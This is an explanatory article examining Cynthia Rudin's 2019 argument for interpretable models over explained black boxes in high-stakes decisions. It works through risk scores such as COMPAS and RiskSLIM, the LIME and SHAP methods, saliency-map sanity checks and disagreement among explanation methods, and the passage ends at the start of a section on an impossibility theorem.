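# Interpretable Models and Explained Black Boxes: The Distinction, Cynthia Rudin's 2019 Argument and Its Critics

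## What is an interpretable model, and what is an explained black box?

A predictive model is a formula or procedure that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether police will arrest a released prisoner again. In machine learning, a computer works out the formula from past cases. People can read some of these models directly, much as they read a tax table. Other models contain millions of numbers or belong to a company that keeps them secret, and anyone who wants to know how they reach their outputs depends on a second procedure that produces an explanation afterwards.

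Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called readable models interpretable in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that high-stakes decisions, such as those in courts and hospitals, should rest on interpretable models and not on explained black boxes, which are black boxes with explanations attached. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in May 2019, and most later authors cite it by that year.

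### Features, training and test sets

A model's features are the facts that go into it, such as a person's age or number of prior arrests. Tabular data have one row per person and one column per feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) also requires each column to be meaningful on its own, as age or a past stroke is. It classes images as raw data because a single pixel means nothing on its own, and it classes sound and text as raw data too.

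Developers set a model's weights, the numbers inside it, by training. *Risk Assessment Explained*, a guide from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, describes this process for the risk tools that courts use. The developer supplies records of past cases, each with its features and known outcome, and the computer adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible.

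A model can fit its training data and still fail on new people, because with enough weights it can store the peculiarities of the people it was trained on. Developers therefore hold some records back as a test set and measure accuracy on those. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) used the records of 22,530 people released from prison, 59% of whom were later rearrested. They measured accuracy by the AUC ("area under the curve"). If every person who was rearrested is paired with every person who was not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the rearrested person the higher score. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

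Ustun and Rudin split the records into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The average AUC on the held-out parts was 0.697 (a summary table in the same paper has 0.699), and the final model's AUC on its own training data was 0.701. The gap is so small that the model can have memorised very little. It is still a modest predictor, since it fails to correctly rank about three in ten pairs of one positive and one negative case.

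### Two ways to be a black box

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, so that outsiders cannot see it. A model can meet either condition without the other. For example, several companies publish the complete weights of large neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic. Anyone can download and inspect those weights, but nobody can follow the calculation by reading them.

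COMPAS, a score that United States courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is the opposite case. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article on risk-assessment tools, defendants answer 137 questions, including whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software then returns a number from 1 to 10, with 8 and above labelled "High". The company Equivant owns the formula that turns the answers into a score and keeps it secret. Rudin concludes from the tool's documentation that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if Equivant released it. The secrecy may cover little more than the formula, since The Appeal points out that the questionnaires and training manuals for even the most closely guarded tools are freely available.

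The distinction affects which remedies would work. A court or legislature could end the secrecy of COMPAS by ordering its publication, but such an order would not make a neural network easier to understand if its weights were already public.

### What makes a model interpretable

Rudin's definition of an interpretable model has two parts. The model is "constrained in model form", and the constraint either makes it useful to someone or makes it obey what people already know about the domain. To constrain the form means to rule out, before training starts, most of the formulas that the computer could have chosen. Rudin and colleagues write the training problem in this general shape:

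minimise (average error on the training data + C × interpretability penalty), subject to interpretability constraints

The penalty might be the number of terms in the model, in which case the constant C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to have one term fewer. A constraint is stricter because the model must satisfy it, however much accuracy that loses. Without the penalty and the constraints, the computer only minimizes error, and nothing ensures that a person can read the resulting model.

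Ustun and Rudin worked under such constraints when they built a score for the Massachusetts General Hospital that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of having a seizure. Their medical collaborators allowed at most four inputs, so that physicians could easily check the score and use it on the ward. They also required that a history of seizures never lower the estimated risk. This rule reflects medical knowledge that the data might have contradicted by accident.

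Neither rule would make sense everywhere, so Rudin holds that "there cannot be an all-purpose definition". For tabular data she often relies on sparsity, meaning the use of few features, rules or terms, and cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two. Sparsity is no help with photographs, because a classifier that used only a handful of pixels would be no easier to understand.

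Rudin also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models, where a person can see how all the variables act jointly, to models with a light constraint. For instance, a lightly constrained model's output might have to rise whenever a certain input rises, but the model could otherwise be arbitrarily complex. In the later survey, Rudin and colleagues refer to fully and partially interpretable models and say that for most tabular problems they prefer a model whose whole calculation people can understand.

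Plenty of black boxes would also count as "useful to someone", so the definition has to rely mainly on the constraint on form to exclude them. Other authors draw the line elsewhere or not at all. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, report that many authors do not distinguish between the two terms, though they adopt Rudin's division for their own survey.

### Explanations after the fact

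A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model that a separate procedure produces afterwards. In the most common form, according to Rudin, it is a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. There are four main families:

- A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, that someone fits to the black box's predictions instead of to the real outcomes.
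- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, for example how much each fact about an applicant counted towards a refused loan, a case that *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods.
- A saliency map is a feature attribution for images and marks the pixels that most influenced the prediction.
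- A counterfactual explanation describes a smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a refused borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

These explanations are deliberately partial. The borrower learns one way to get over the threshold, but not what effect a higher income would have had. The explanations also describe how the model works, not how the world works. An attribution that assigns a large number to age does not establish that youth causes crime. Nor do the weights of an interpretable model establish causes, since they reflect associations in the training data.

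### One prisoner, two models

Rudin's article prints the scoring system that came out of the prison records. A scoring system is a model that adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk, and a program called RiskSLIM chose the features and the points for this one. The complete model is:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
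| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Age at release 18 to 24 | +1 |
| Age at release 40 or over | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest within three years | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

For example, a man who leaves prison at 22 with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests and one for his age. The other three lines add no points, so his score is 2 and his risk is 73.1%. The risk is calculated from the score with a standard formula, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, or about 2.7.

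A judge can do this with a pencil and see what would change the answer. Two more arrests would put the man at 88.1%. Release at 25 instead of 22 would put him at 50.0%. The table looks crude here, because it is implausible that a person becomes so much safer on his twenty-fifth birthday. A defence lawyer whose client is 24 and ten months can make that argument from the table alone. Rudin and colleagues accept that people may distrust an interpretable model after reading it. In their view, such models let users decide whether to trust them.

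A court could understand every step of a points table built from another place's records and still get the risks wrong. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports tables that RiskSLIM produced from two other sets of records to predict a new offence within two years. The table for Broward County, Florida, adds one point for being 31 or younger at the current charge and one for having four or more prior misdemeanour charges. The Kentucky table uses only prior arrests, adding one point at two arrests, another at three and another at five.

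Now suppose that the court uses a large tree ensemble. The following case is an invented illustration, and no real system produced its numbers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a prediction, and an ensemble combines the predictions of many trees, here 500 of them drawing on 48 features. For the same man the ensemble returns a risk of 71%. A separate program supplies a feature attribution:

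| Contribution to this prediction (invented) | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average risk in the data | 59 |
| Age 22 | +8 |
| Three prior arrests | +5 |
| No arrest under a local ordinance | −3 |
| Other 45 features together | +2 |
| Predicted risk | 71 |

The court learns from this that the man's age and record raised the estimate. It cannot check the 71%, because that would mean tracing him through 500 trees. The +8 applies only to this man with this record, so the court cannot tell from it what the estimate would have been if he had been released at 25, or how much the same age would count against someone with no prior arrests. A clerk's typing error in one of the other 45 features could go unnoticed because their effects are combined in the +2.

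Someone with access to the software could rerun it with a different age and see the new figure, which may be enough to answer a single well-chosen question. But each run gives the result for only one set of inputs, and if the model is secret as well as complicated, the court needs the owner's cooperation for every run. The ensemble might still predict better than the other model, but that has to be measured and can't be judged from the layout of the two tables.

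### Fidelity and faithfulness

There are two ways to ask whether a post-hoc explanation is right. Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the explanation reproduces the black box's outputs. For a surrogate model that gives yes-or-no answers, it is a simple proportion:

fidelity = (cases in which surrogate and black box agree) / (all cases examined)

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the black box, not how accurately they predict real outcomes. A surrogate with 100% fidelity is therefore wrong about the future exactly as often as the black box it imitates.

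An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that the model performs. Rudin uses an example from criminal justice to show that an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal history but not race. In all the data sets she and her colleagues have worked with, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black. The surrogate would have high fidelity because it matched most of the black box's outputs, but it would mislead a defendant about why he got his score, since the black box does not use race.

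The problem does not come up with the five-line scoring system, because the points that a judge adds are the model's computation. With a black box, fidelity is easier to check than faithfulness. Anyone who can submit cases to the model and collect its answers can measure fidelity, even if the owner never reveals the formula. Confirming faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the model's internal computation, which people, by definition, cannot see or cannot follow in a black box.

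## What does the 2019 paper argue?

Rudin first made her argument in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), a short paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The workshop was called Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning, and the trend Rudin wanted to correct was the sudden growth of research on post-hoc explanations. She posted the paper on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in November 2018 and expanded it into the journal article of May 2019. She dropped "Please" from the journal title and added "and Use Interpretable Models Instead".

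Much of the money for this research came from DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense. In August 2016 DARPA invited proposals for a programme on explainable artificial intelligence, and its announcement included a chart in which models lose accuracy as they become easier to explain. Rudin, who also received DARPA funding, objected that the chart was not based on data. The assumption behind the chart also shaped a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin read European data-protection law as requiring at most an explanation of an automated decision, not an interpretable model. She wrote that she would consider the paper a success if it shifted, even slightly, the assumption that accurate predictions need a black box.

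### The premises and the conclusion

The argument covers high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which means finding out why a model goes wrong. Rudin describes high-stakes applications as those that "deeply impact human lives" and takes her examples from bail, parole, medicine, air pollution and the electricity grid. She gives no test for borderline cases. She doesn't number her premises either, but in order they come to this:

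1. For most high-stakes problems, and especially those with tabular data, people who make the effort can build an interpretable model that predicts as well as the best black box.
2. Post-hoc explanations are too unreliable or too incomplete to make up for a model that nobody can read.
3. Black boxes also cause trouble that no explanation removes, because users cannot easily combine the output with other facts or notice mistakes in the input.
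4. Organisations prefer black boxes for reasons of profit, effort and belief, and none of these reasons justifies the harm to the people whom the decisions affect.
5. Therefore nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The conclusion depends most on the first premise. If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, even a small defect in the explanations is a reason to prefer the readable model, and better explanation methods would at most make the black box equally good. If the readable model predicts worse, somebody has to weigh its extra errors against the drawbacks described in the second and third premises, and Rudin gives no rule for doing so.

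Rudin would allow black boxes under some conditions, even for high-stakes decisions, though people who know the paper by its title often take it for a condemnation of all black boxes. The abstract encourages that reading by promising to explain, without attaching a condition, why "explainable black boxes should be avoided in high-stakes decisions". But the rule she proposes for regulators forbids a black box only where "there exists an interpretable model with the same level of performance", and her closing section asks policy makers not to accept black boxes without "significant attempts" at interpretable ones. Rudin also recommends using black boxes during development, even for high-stakes projects, because they give a baseline accuracy for the interpretable model to match. She warns that applying her rule too broadly could drive companies out of fields where they do some good. In *The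 Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) also distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes decisions and allow a black box where it is absolutely necessary.

Rudin grants that some high-stakes application may need a complete black box, but says she has not yet come across one. Anyone who generalises from her experience will come close to supporting a ban on black boxes in courts and hospitals, so the common reading of the paper is more accurate about practice than about the logic of her argument. Such a ban would rest on one researcher's projects, though, and a single well-documented counterexample would justify an exception.

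### Five complaints

Rudin supports the first three premises with five complaints about explained black boxes:

- Researchers wrongly assume that a model must lose accuracy to become interpretable.
- A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box completely could replace it.
- A correct explanation may still leave out too much to make sense, as when a saliency map marks the important part of a photograph but gives no hint of how the network uses it.
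- Judges and doctors cannot easily combine a black-box score with facts that are missing from the database.
- People make typing errors in long questionnaires, and a black box makes those errors hard to spot.

The workshop paper has only four of these, with typing errors in a side note about COMPAS.

### Facts outside the database

A judge usually knows things about a defendant that no database contains. For example, the crime may have been far worse than the standard charge suggests. Rudin objects that a judge who has only a black-box score cannot work out how much such a fact should raise or lower it. She points out that COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so the judge has to add it by hand, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who thinks the score already includes the seriousness of the crime will make no adjustment, and so will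 leave it out of the final estimate.

A readable model lets its users see what information it leaves out. In later lecture slides, Rudin uses the example of 2HELPS2B, a points score for seizure risk in hospital patients. One version gives one point for each of five findings, including a previous seizure, and two points for brief rhythmic discharges, a pattern in the recording of the brain's electrical activity. A doctor who knows something else about the patient can see that the score doesn't include it and adjust the result. The slides also report that the score cut the duration of monitoring by 63.6% per patient. That figure reflects the use of the score as a whole, so it isn't evidence that doctors' own adjustments improved the predictions.

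COMPAS is a poor example for a claim about black boxes in general, because the judge's problem is that she doesn't know which inputs the score uses. A note on the printout that the score ignores the seriousness of the current offence would solve that problem without revealing the formula. Rudin concedes part of this in an appendix, where she notes that if a model is complicated but public, people at least know which variables it uses.

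*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested almost exactly this remedy with an online task in which people predicted the demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions and sometimes had private information that the algorithm lacked. Participants tended to average their own guess with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew anything useful. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. A third experiment steered people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, and the error fell by 34%.

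Forecasting sales online is very different from setting bail, and the 25% does not measure how much more people would gain from a model they could read in full. Still, a list of inputs evidently removes much of the difficulty without simplifying the model.

Does complexity add a difficulty of its own? Take the 22-year-old prisoner from the previous section. Suppose that the judge learns he has a steady job waiting, and that she believes this halves his odds of arrest. The scoring system puts his risk at 73.1%, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1, and halving the odds brings the risk down to 57.6%. The invented 500-tree ensemble puts it at 71%, and the same step gives 55.0%. The sum is equally easy for both models because it uses nothing but the output. (A COMPAS score from 1 to 10 would first need converting into a probability.)

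The hard part is deciding whether halving is right, because the model may already have counted some of the job's effect through features correlated with employment, and the judge would then count it twice. She can see that only age and arrest record in the five-line scoring system could overlap with the job, but she might know the names of all 48 features in the ensemble and still be unable to tell how much of the job's effect they already capture. Complexity is therefore a real disadvantage here, but a narrower one than Rudin's wording suggests. A short model also has a disadvantage, because it leaves out more facts and the judge has to make more of these adjustments by guesswork.

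Making a model readable may not help people judge how much weight to give its advice. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, 288 participants predicted house prices with the help of different models. Transparent models, particularly sparse ones, improved the predictions people later made on their own. But the black boxes and the more complex transparent models were the ones that helped people learn how much weight to give the advice. This was a laboratory task with far lower stakes than a prison sentence, but the result goes against Rudin's expectation.

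People can also bring in outside knowledge without reading the model. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes finding cases that predictive algorithms cannot tell apart and testing whether experts can. If they can, they must know something that isn't in the data, and their judgement can correct the prediction for those cases. The test needs many past cases in which experts gave their opinion, so it would suit a busy hospital department better than a judge considering one unusual crime.

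### The cheapest way to reverse a decision

Some legal scholars and computer scientists have defended black boxes by arguing that counterfactual explanations give people useful information while protecting the company's secret.

Rudin replies that there may be more than one change that would have reversed a refusal. In one of her examples, a borrower could have qualified by owing $5,000 less and having 50% more in savings, or else by finding a job that paid $500 more a week. A lender who wants to be helpful should mention whichever is easier, and that depends on the borrower. One person can sell a car to pay off debt but has no prospect of a better job, while another has just received a job offer. In the form of an optimisation problem, the useful explanation is the solution to:

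minimise (cost of the change to this borrower), subject to the model approving the changed application

The lender knows the model and the borrower knows how hard each change would be, so neither can solve the problem alone. Rudin thinks asking borrowers would rarely work, because this information is very hard to obtain and can change as they try to make the changes. For example, a borrower who tries to get a raise may find it much harder than she expected.

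Unlike the complaint that explanations are inaccurate, this objection applies even to accurate ones. A counterfactual that the lender found by running the model itself is exactly right about the one change it describes, but it may still be of no use to the borrower.

The lender could avoid some of these problems by offering several alternatives, or a web page where borrowers can enter different figures and see the result. Nobody would then have to ask how hard each change would be for a borrower, because she could choose the easiest herself. Rudin doesn't discuss either idea in her appendix on counterfactuals. Both would help a borrower with two or three realistic options, though she could still miss an easier one that she never thought to try. Also, the more figures she can test, the less of the model stays secret.

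For loan decisions, Rudin prefers a set of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse an applicant. Her example refuses anyone who has both a short credit history and at least one bad past trade, at least four bad past trades, or both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Even if the full model had hundreds of such rules, the lender would only have to show a refused applicant one rule that applied to her. That rule would be a complete reason for the refusal, because nothing else in her record could have changed the outcome. She would not learn from it how to get the loan, however, because if a second rule also applied to her, she could fix the first problem and still be refused. To find the easiest way to qualify, she would need to see every rule that could apply to her, and a lender who keeps the model secret won't show her all of them.

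### Three obstacles

Rudin admits that organisations have reasons to choose black boxes even for high-stakes decisions, and she discusses three of them.

Rudin treats profit as the most serious obstacle to interpretable models. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could do the calculation themselves, and nobody can sell licences for a short list of rules on age and prior offences. Companies that keep their models secret also have a reason to make them complex, because competitors could easily reverse-engineer a model with few inputs. A prisoner may serve extra years because of an error in an overcomplicated score, while the company that made it loses nothing. Rudin compares this with the rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She thinks only policy can overcome the obstacle, and one of her suggestions is to pay developers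 a lump sum for an interpretable model and then release it to the public.

The second obstacle is that interpretable models take more effort to build. Constraints make the training problem harder to solve, and somebody who knows the field has to decide what interpretable should mean there and which features to construct. Many organisations employ no one with that expertise. If the data are clean and complete, a standard black box is much less work. Rudin answers that the expense of analysts' and computers' time is small compared with the harm of a bad decision about someone's liberty or health. That is convincing for a score that a whole state's courts will use, because the expense is spread over many thousands of cases. It is less convincing for a small hospital that needs a model for a few hundred patients a year, unless somebody else has already built one that fits its patients.

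The third is the belief that black boxes uncover hidden patterns in the data. Rudin replies that it isn't clear that a transparent model would miss those patterns. Whether this reply works depends on accuracy. Patterns that only the black box finds are not improving its predictions if a transparent model is at least as accurate. But Rudin accepts that deep neural networks once predicted better for images. In such cases the belief has some merit, and she has to show that an interpretable network can match the black box's accuracy.

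### Two failures

Two of the failures that Rudin describes in her discussion of profit support her case less well than they first seem to.

During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter, which used a proprietary machine-learning model. Rudin, citing a report in the *Sacramento Bee*, says the rating was "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities" while several other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. She adds that the Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have been reliable. She writes that "We will never find out" what caused the error.

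The case cannot show that a black box was to blame if nobody outside the company knows the cause. The model could have been too complicated for its own engineers to check, but a broken sensor or old data could have produced the same rating, and a readable formula would have made the same error with either fault. The case does show a drawback of secrecy, since outsiders could not trace the fault or judge whether it would recur. It also shows that people can sometimes catch a black box's mistake without looking inside it, as they did here by comparing the rating with other models and with the ash on their cars. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed the technology if the law had required transparency.

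The other failure comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well neural networks trained to detect pneumonia performed on images from other hospitals. Rudin reports that the network was picking up the word "portable" printed on some of the images. Hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the word is a clue to how sick someone is, but it has nothing to do with what the lungs look like.

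Here the cause is known, and the example supports Rudin's warning that a model can score well for bad reasons, but not her preference for interpretable models over explained ones. She writes that the fault would never have gone unnoticed with "an interpretable model, or even an explainable model". A saliency map with a bright patch over the word would have been enough to make a radiologist suspicious, even though it would not have shown what the network did with those pixels. Finding such faults is troubleshooting, one of the two purposes for which Rudin wants interpretable models, so her concession matters beyond this one network. The concession is limited, however, because the word occupies a definite spot on the image. If the portable machines had instead made the whole picture slightly darker, a saliency map might have revealed nothing obvious.

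## How are black boxes explained, and how closely do the explanations match?

Rudin's second premise is that explanations cannot make up for an unreadable model. Judging it requires knowing what explanation programs compute. LIME and SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. They feed the model altered versions of a case, record the outputs and condense the results into one number per feature. Most saliency maps also require access to the network's internals.

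### LIME

A model may behave simply near a single case even if nobody could describe it as a whole. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on that idea and introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). One of the models they explained sorted newsgroup posts into two classes, Christianity and atheism. For a single post, LIME works like this:

1. It lists the words in the post. Each word counts only as present or absent, whatever form of the text the classifier itself uses.
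2. It makes thousands of copies of the post and deletes a random selection of words from each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It picks a handful of words and fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities, so that each word gets one number and the sum of the numbers approximates the classifier's output.

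The numbers from the last step are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that solves:

minimise L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = e^(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the original post and z runs over the altered copies. L adds up the squared differences between the black box and the linear model, and the weight π makes differences count for more on copies more similar to the original. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and in practice Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words in the linear model. LIME therefore produces a surrogate model meant to hold only near one case, and its coefficients serve as a feature attribution.

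The newsgroup classifier classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But the explanation of its prediction for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%.

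They also deliberately trained a flawed classifier to see whether people would find the fault. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a clue the model might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This supports using post-hoc explanations for troubleshooting, a use Rudin partly conceded in the case of the pneumonia network.

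Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because LIME explains images by greying out patches and the sepia tone is in every patch. They add that there may be no linear model that fits if the black box is highly irregular even close to the case being explained.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to small decision trees and sparse regressions that used at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Because the test required models whose workings were already known, it can't establish that LIME does as well on models people can't interpret. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting LIME's linear model itself introduces uncertainty.

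### SHAP

Shapley values are a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the method to a model's features and called the result SHAP.

Suppose that somebody reveals the facts about a case to the model one at a time. With nothing revealed, the prediction is the model's average output, which serves as the baseline. Each new fact moves the prediction up or down, and the size of the move can depend on which facts came earlier. SHAP therefore averages each feature's moves over every possible order:

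φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's expected output when it has only those features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

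Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula gives an additive attribution with all three of the following properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the attributions add up to the prediction. The invented table for the 22-year-old prisoner has this property, since 59 + 8 + 5 − 3 + 2 = 71.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

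The proof shows that only SHAP has these three properties, but it doesn't show that they are the properties a judge or borrower needs.

Computing the formula exactly is rarely possible. The invented ensemble has 48 features, which give about 280 trillion subsets. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP, one such program, uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME but replaces the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues chose by judgement with weights that yield Shapley values.

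Most models also can't run with missing features, so the program has to fill in the ones it withholds. It commonly takes the values from other people's records, as if the features were independent of each other. It may then run the model on a 19-year-old with 30 prior arrests, and the prediction for this improbable person becomes part of the explanation of a real person's prediction.

### Two models with the same attributions

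Even an exact Shapley value can leave out what a user wants to know. For example, suppose two models each use two features that are either present or absent. Model A outputs 1 only if both features are present, while Model B outputs half the number of features present.

| Features present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are present and the baseline is zero. In model A, whichever feature comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each gets (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. In model B, each feature adds 0.5 in either order, so each gets 0.5 again. The two explanations are identical, even though removing one feature lowers the output of model A by 1 and the output of model B by only 0.5.

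If the features were two warning signs on a loan application, an applicant who cleared up one of them would reduce her score to zero under model A but only halve it under model B. She couldn't tell which from the attributions. The attributions are correct, so this illustrates Rudin's complaint that a correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and that name would fit here.

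LIME can distinguish the two models, but only with the right settings. If it weights all four rows of the table equally (and has no penalty), it also assigns 0.5 to each feature in model A. If it gives almost no weight to the row with neither feature, the figure rises towards 1, which is the real effect of removing one feature. Either the user chooses σ or the software uses its default, and someone reading the finished explanation may not know that there was a choice.

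### Saliency maps, a husky and a flute

Researchers have several ways to compute the numbers behind a saliency map:

- The gradient is how much the network's score for a label would change if a pixel changed very slightly.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a completely black one, to the real image.
- GradCAM takes the gradient at one of the network's last layers and marks broad regions.
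- Guided BackProp computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies the results of GradCAM and Guided BackProp to get finer detail.

Rudin's article includes a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, which mark the evidence in the image for a given label. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the husky map might well find it convincing, so Rudin objects to the habit of demonstrating a method with the correct label alone. She writes that because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, the maps for all labels could be alike even if the model were always wrong.

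The figure shows one picture and one method, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier published LIME explanations for three labels of a single photograph: electric guitar, acoustic guitar and Labrador. The explanations highlighted different patches for different labels, and the fretboard accounted for the network's mistaken first guess of an electric guitar. These examples are also hand-picked. Anyone who relies on a saliency map can repeat Rudin's comparison on their own image by generating a map for an absurd label.

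### Saliency maps of ruined networks

If a saliency map mostly traces the edges in a picture, it should hardly change when someone replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on several networks, from small ones that classify handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs.

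In their weight test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end down, and compared the new maps with the original. In their label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps reveal nothing about what the properly trained network learned.

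Gradient and GradCAM maps changed in both tests, as they should. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same in the weight test no matter how much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

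This is strong evidence against using Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM to find faults, because an engineer would get the same map from a working network and a broken one. It isn't evidence against every saliency method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that two methods fully passed the experiment.

Passing these tests is only weak evidence for a method, however. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that uninformative maps can easily score well, since random noise also changes from one run to the next. It adds that strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay strong when the layers above are randomised, so even a good map should change only partly. The tests can expose a method that ignores the network, but they rank the others poorly.

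### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

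Krishna and colleagues turned such remarks into measurements. Their simplest one compares the k features that two explanations rank highest:

feature agreement = (features that appear in both top-k lists) / k

For example, two lists of five features that share three have an agreement of 0.6. Other measures also compare the order of the features or whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four data sets, and found that the methods often disagreed for every type of model and data. They showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

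Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong if they measure different things, as LIME and SHAP do. In model A, LIME can assign almost 1 to a feature while SHAP assigns 0.5, and both figures are correct by their own definitions. Someone who doesn't know what each method measures has no good reason to prefer one to the other. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 knew that the raw numbers were not comparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most. The study is therefore better evidence about how people use attributions than about the accuracy of any one method.

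*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation programs agree about them more often. That would save data scientists some trouble, but agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is useful. For example, SHAP and an equally weighted LIME both assign 0.5 to each feature of model A, but a user still wouldn't learn what happens when one feature is removed.

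### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) began by asking how a model's output will change if one feature of a given case changes. A borrower might ask this to learn whether a higher income would help, or an engineer to learn whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

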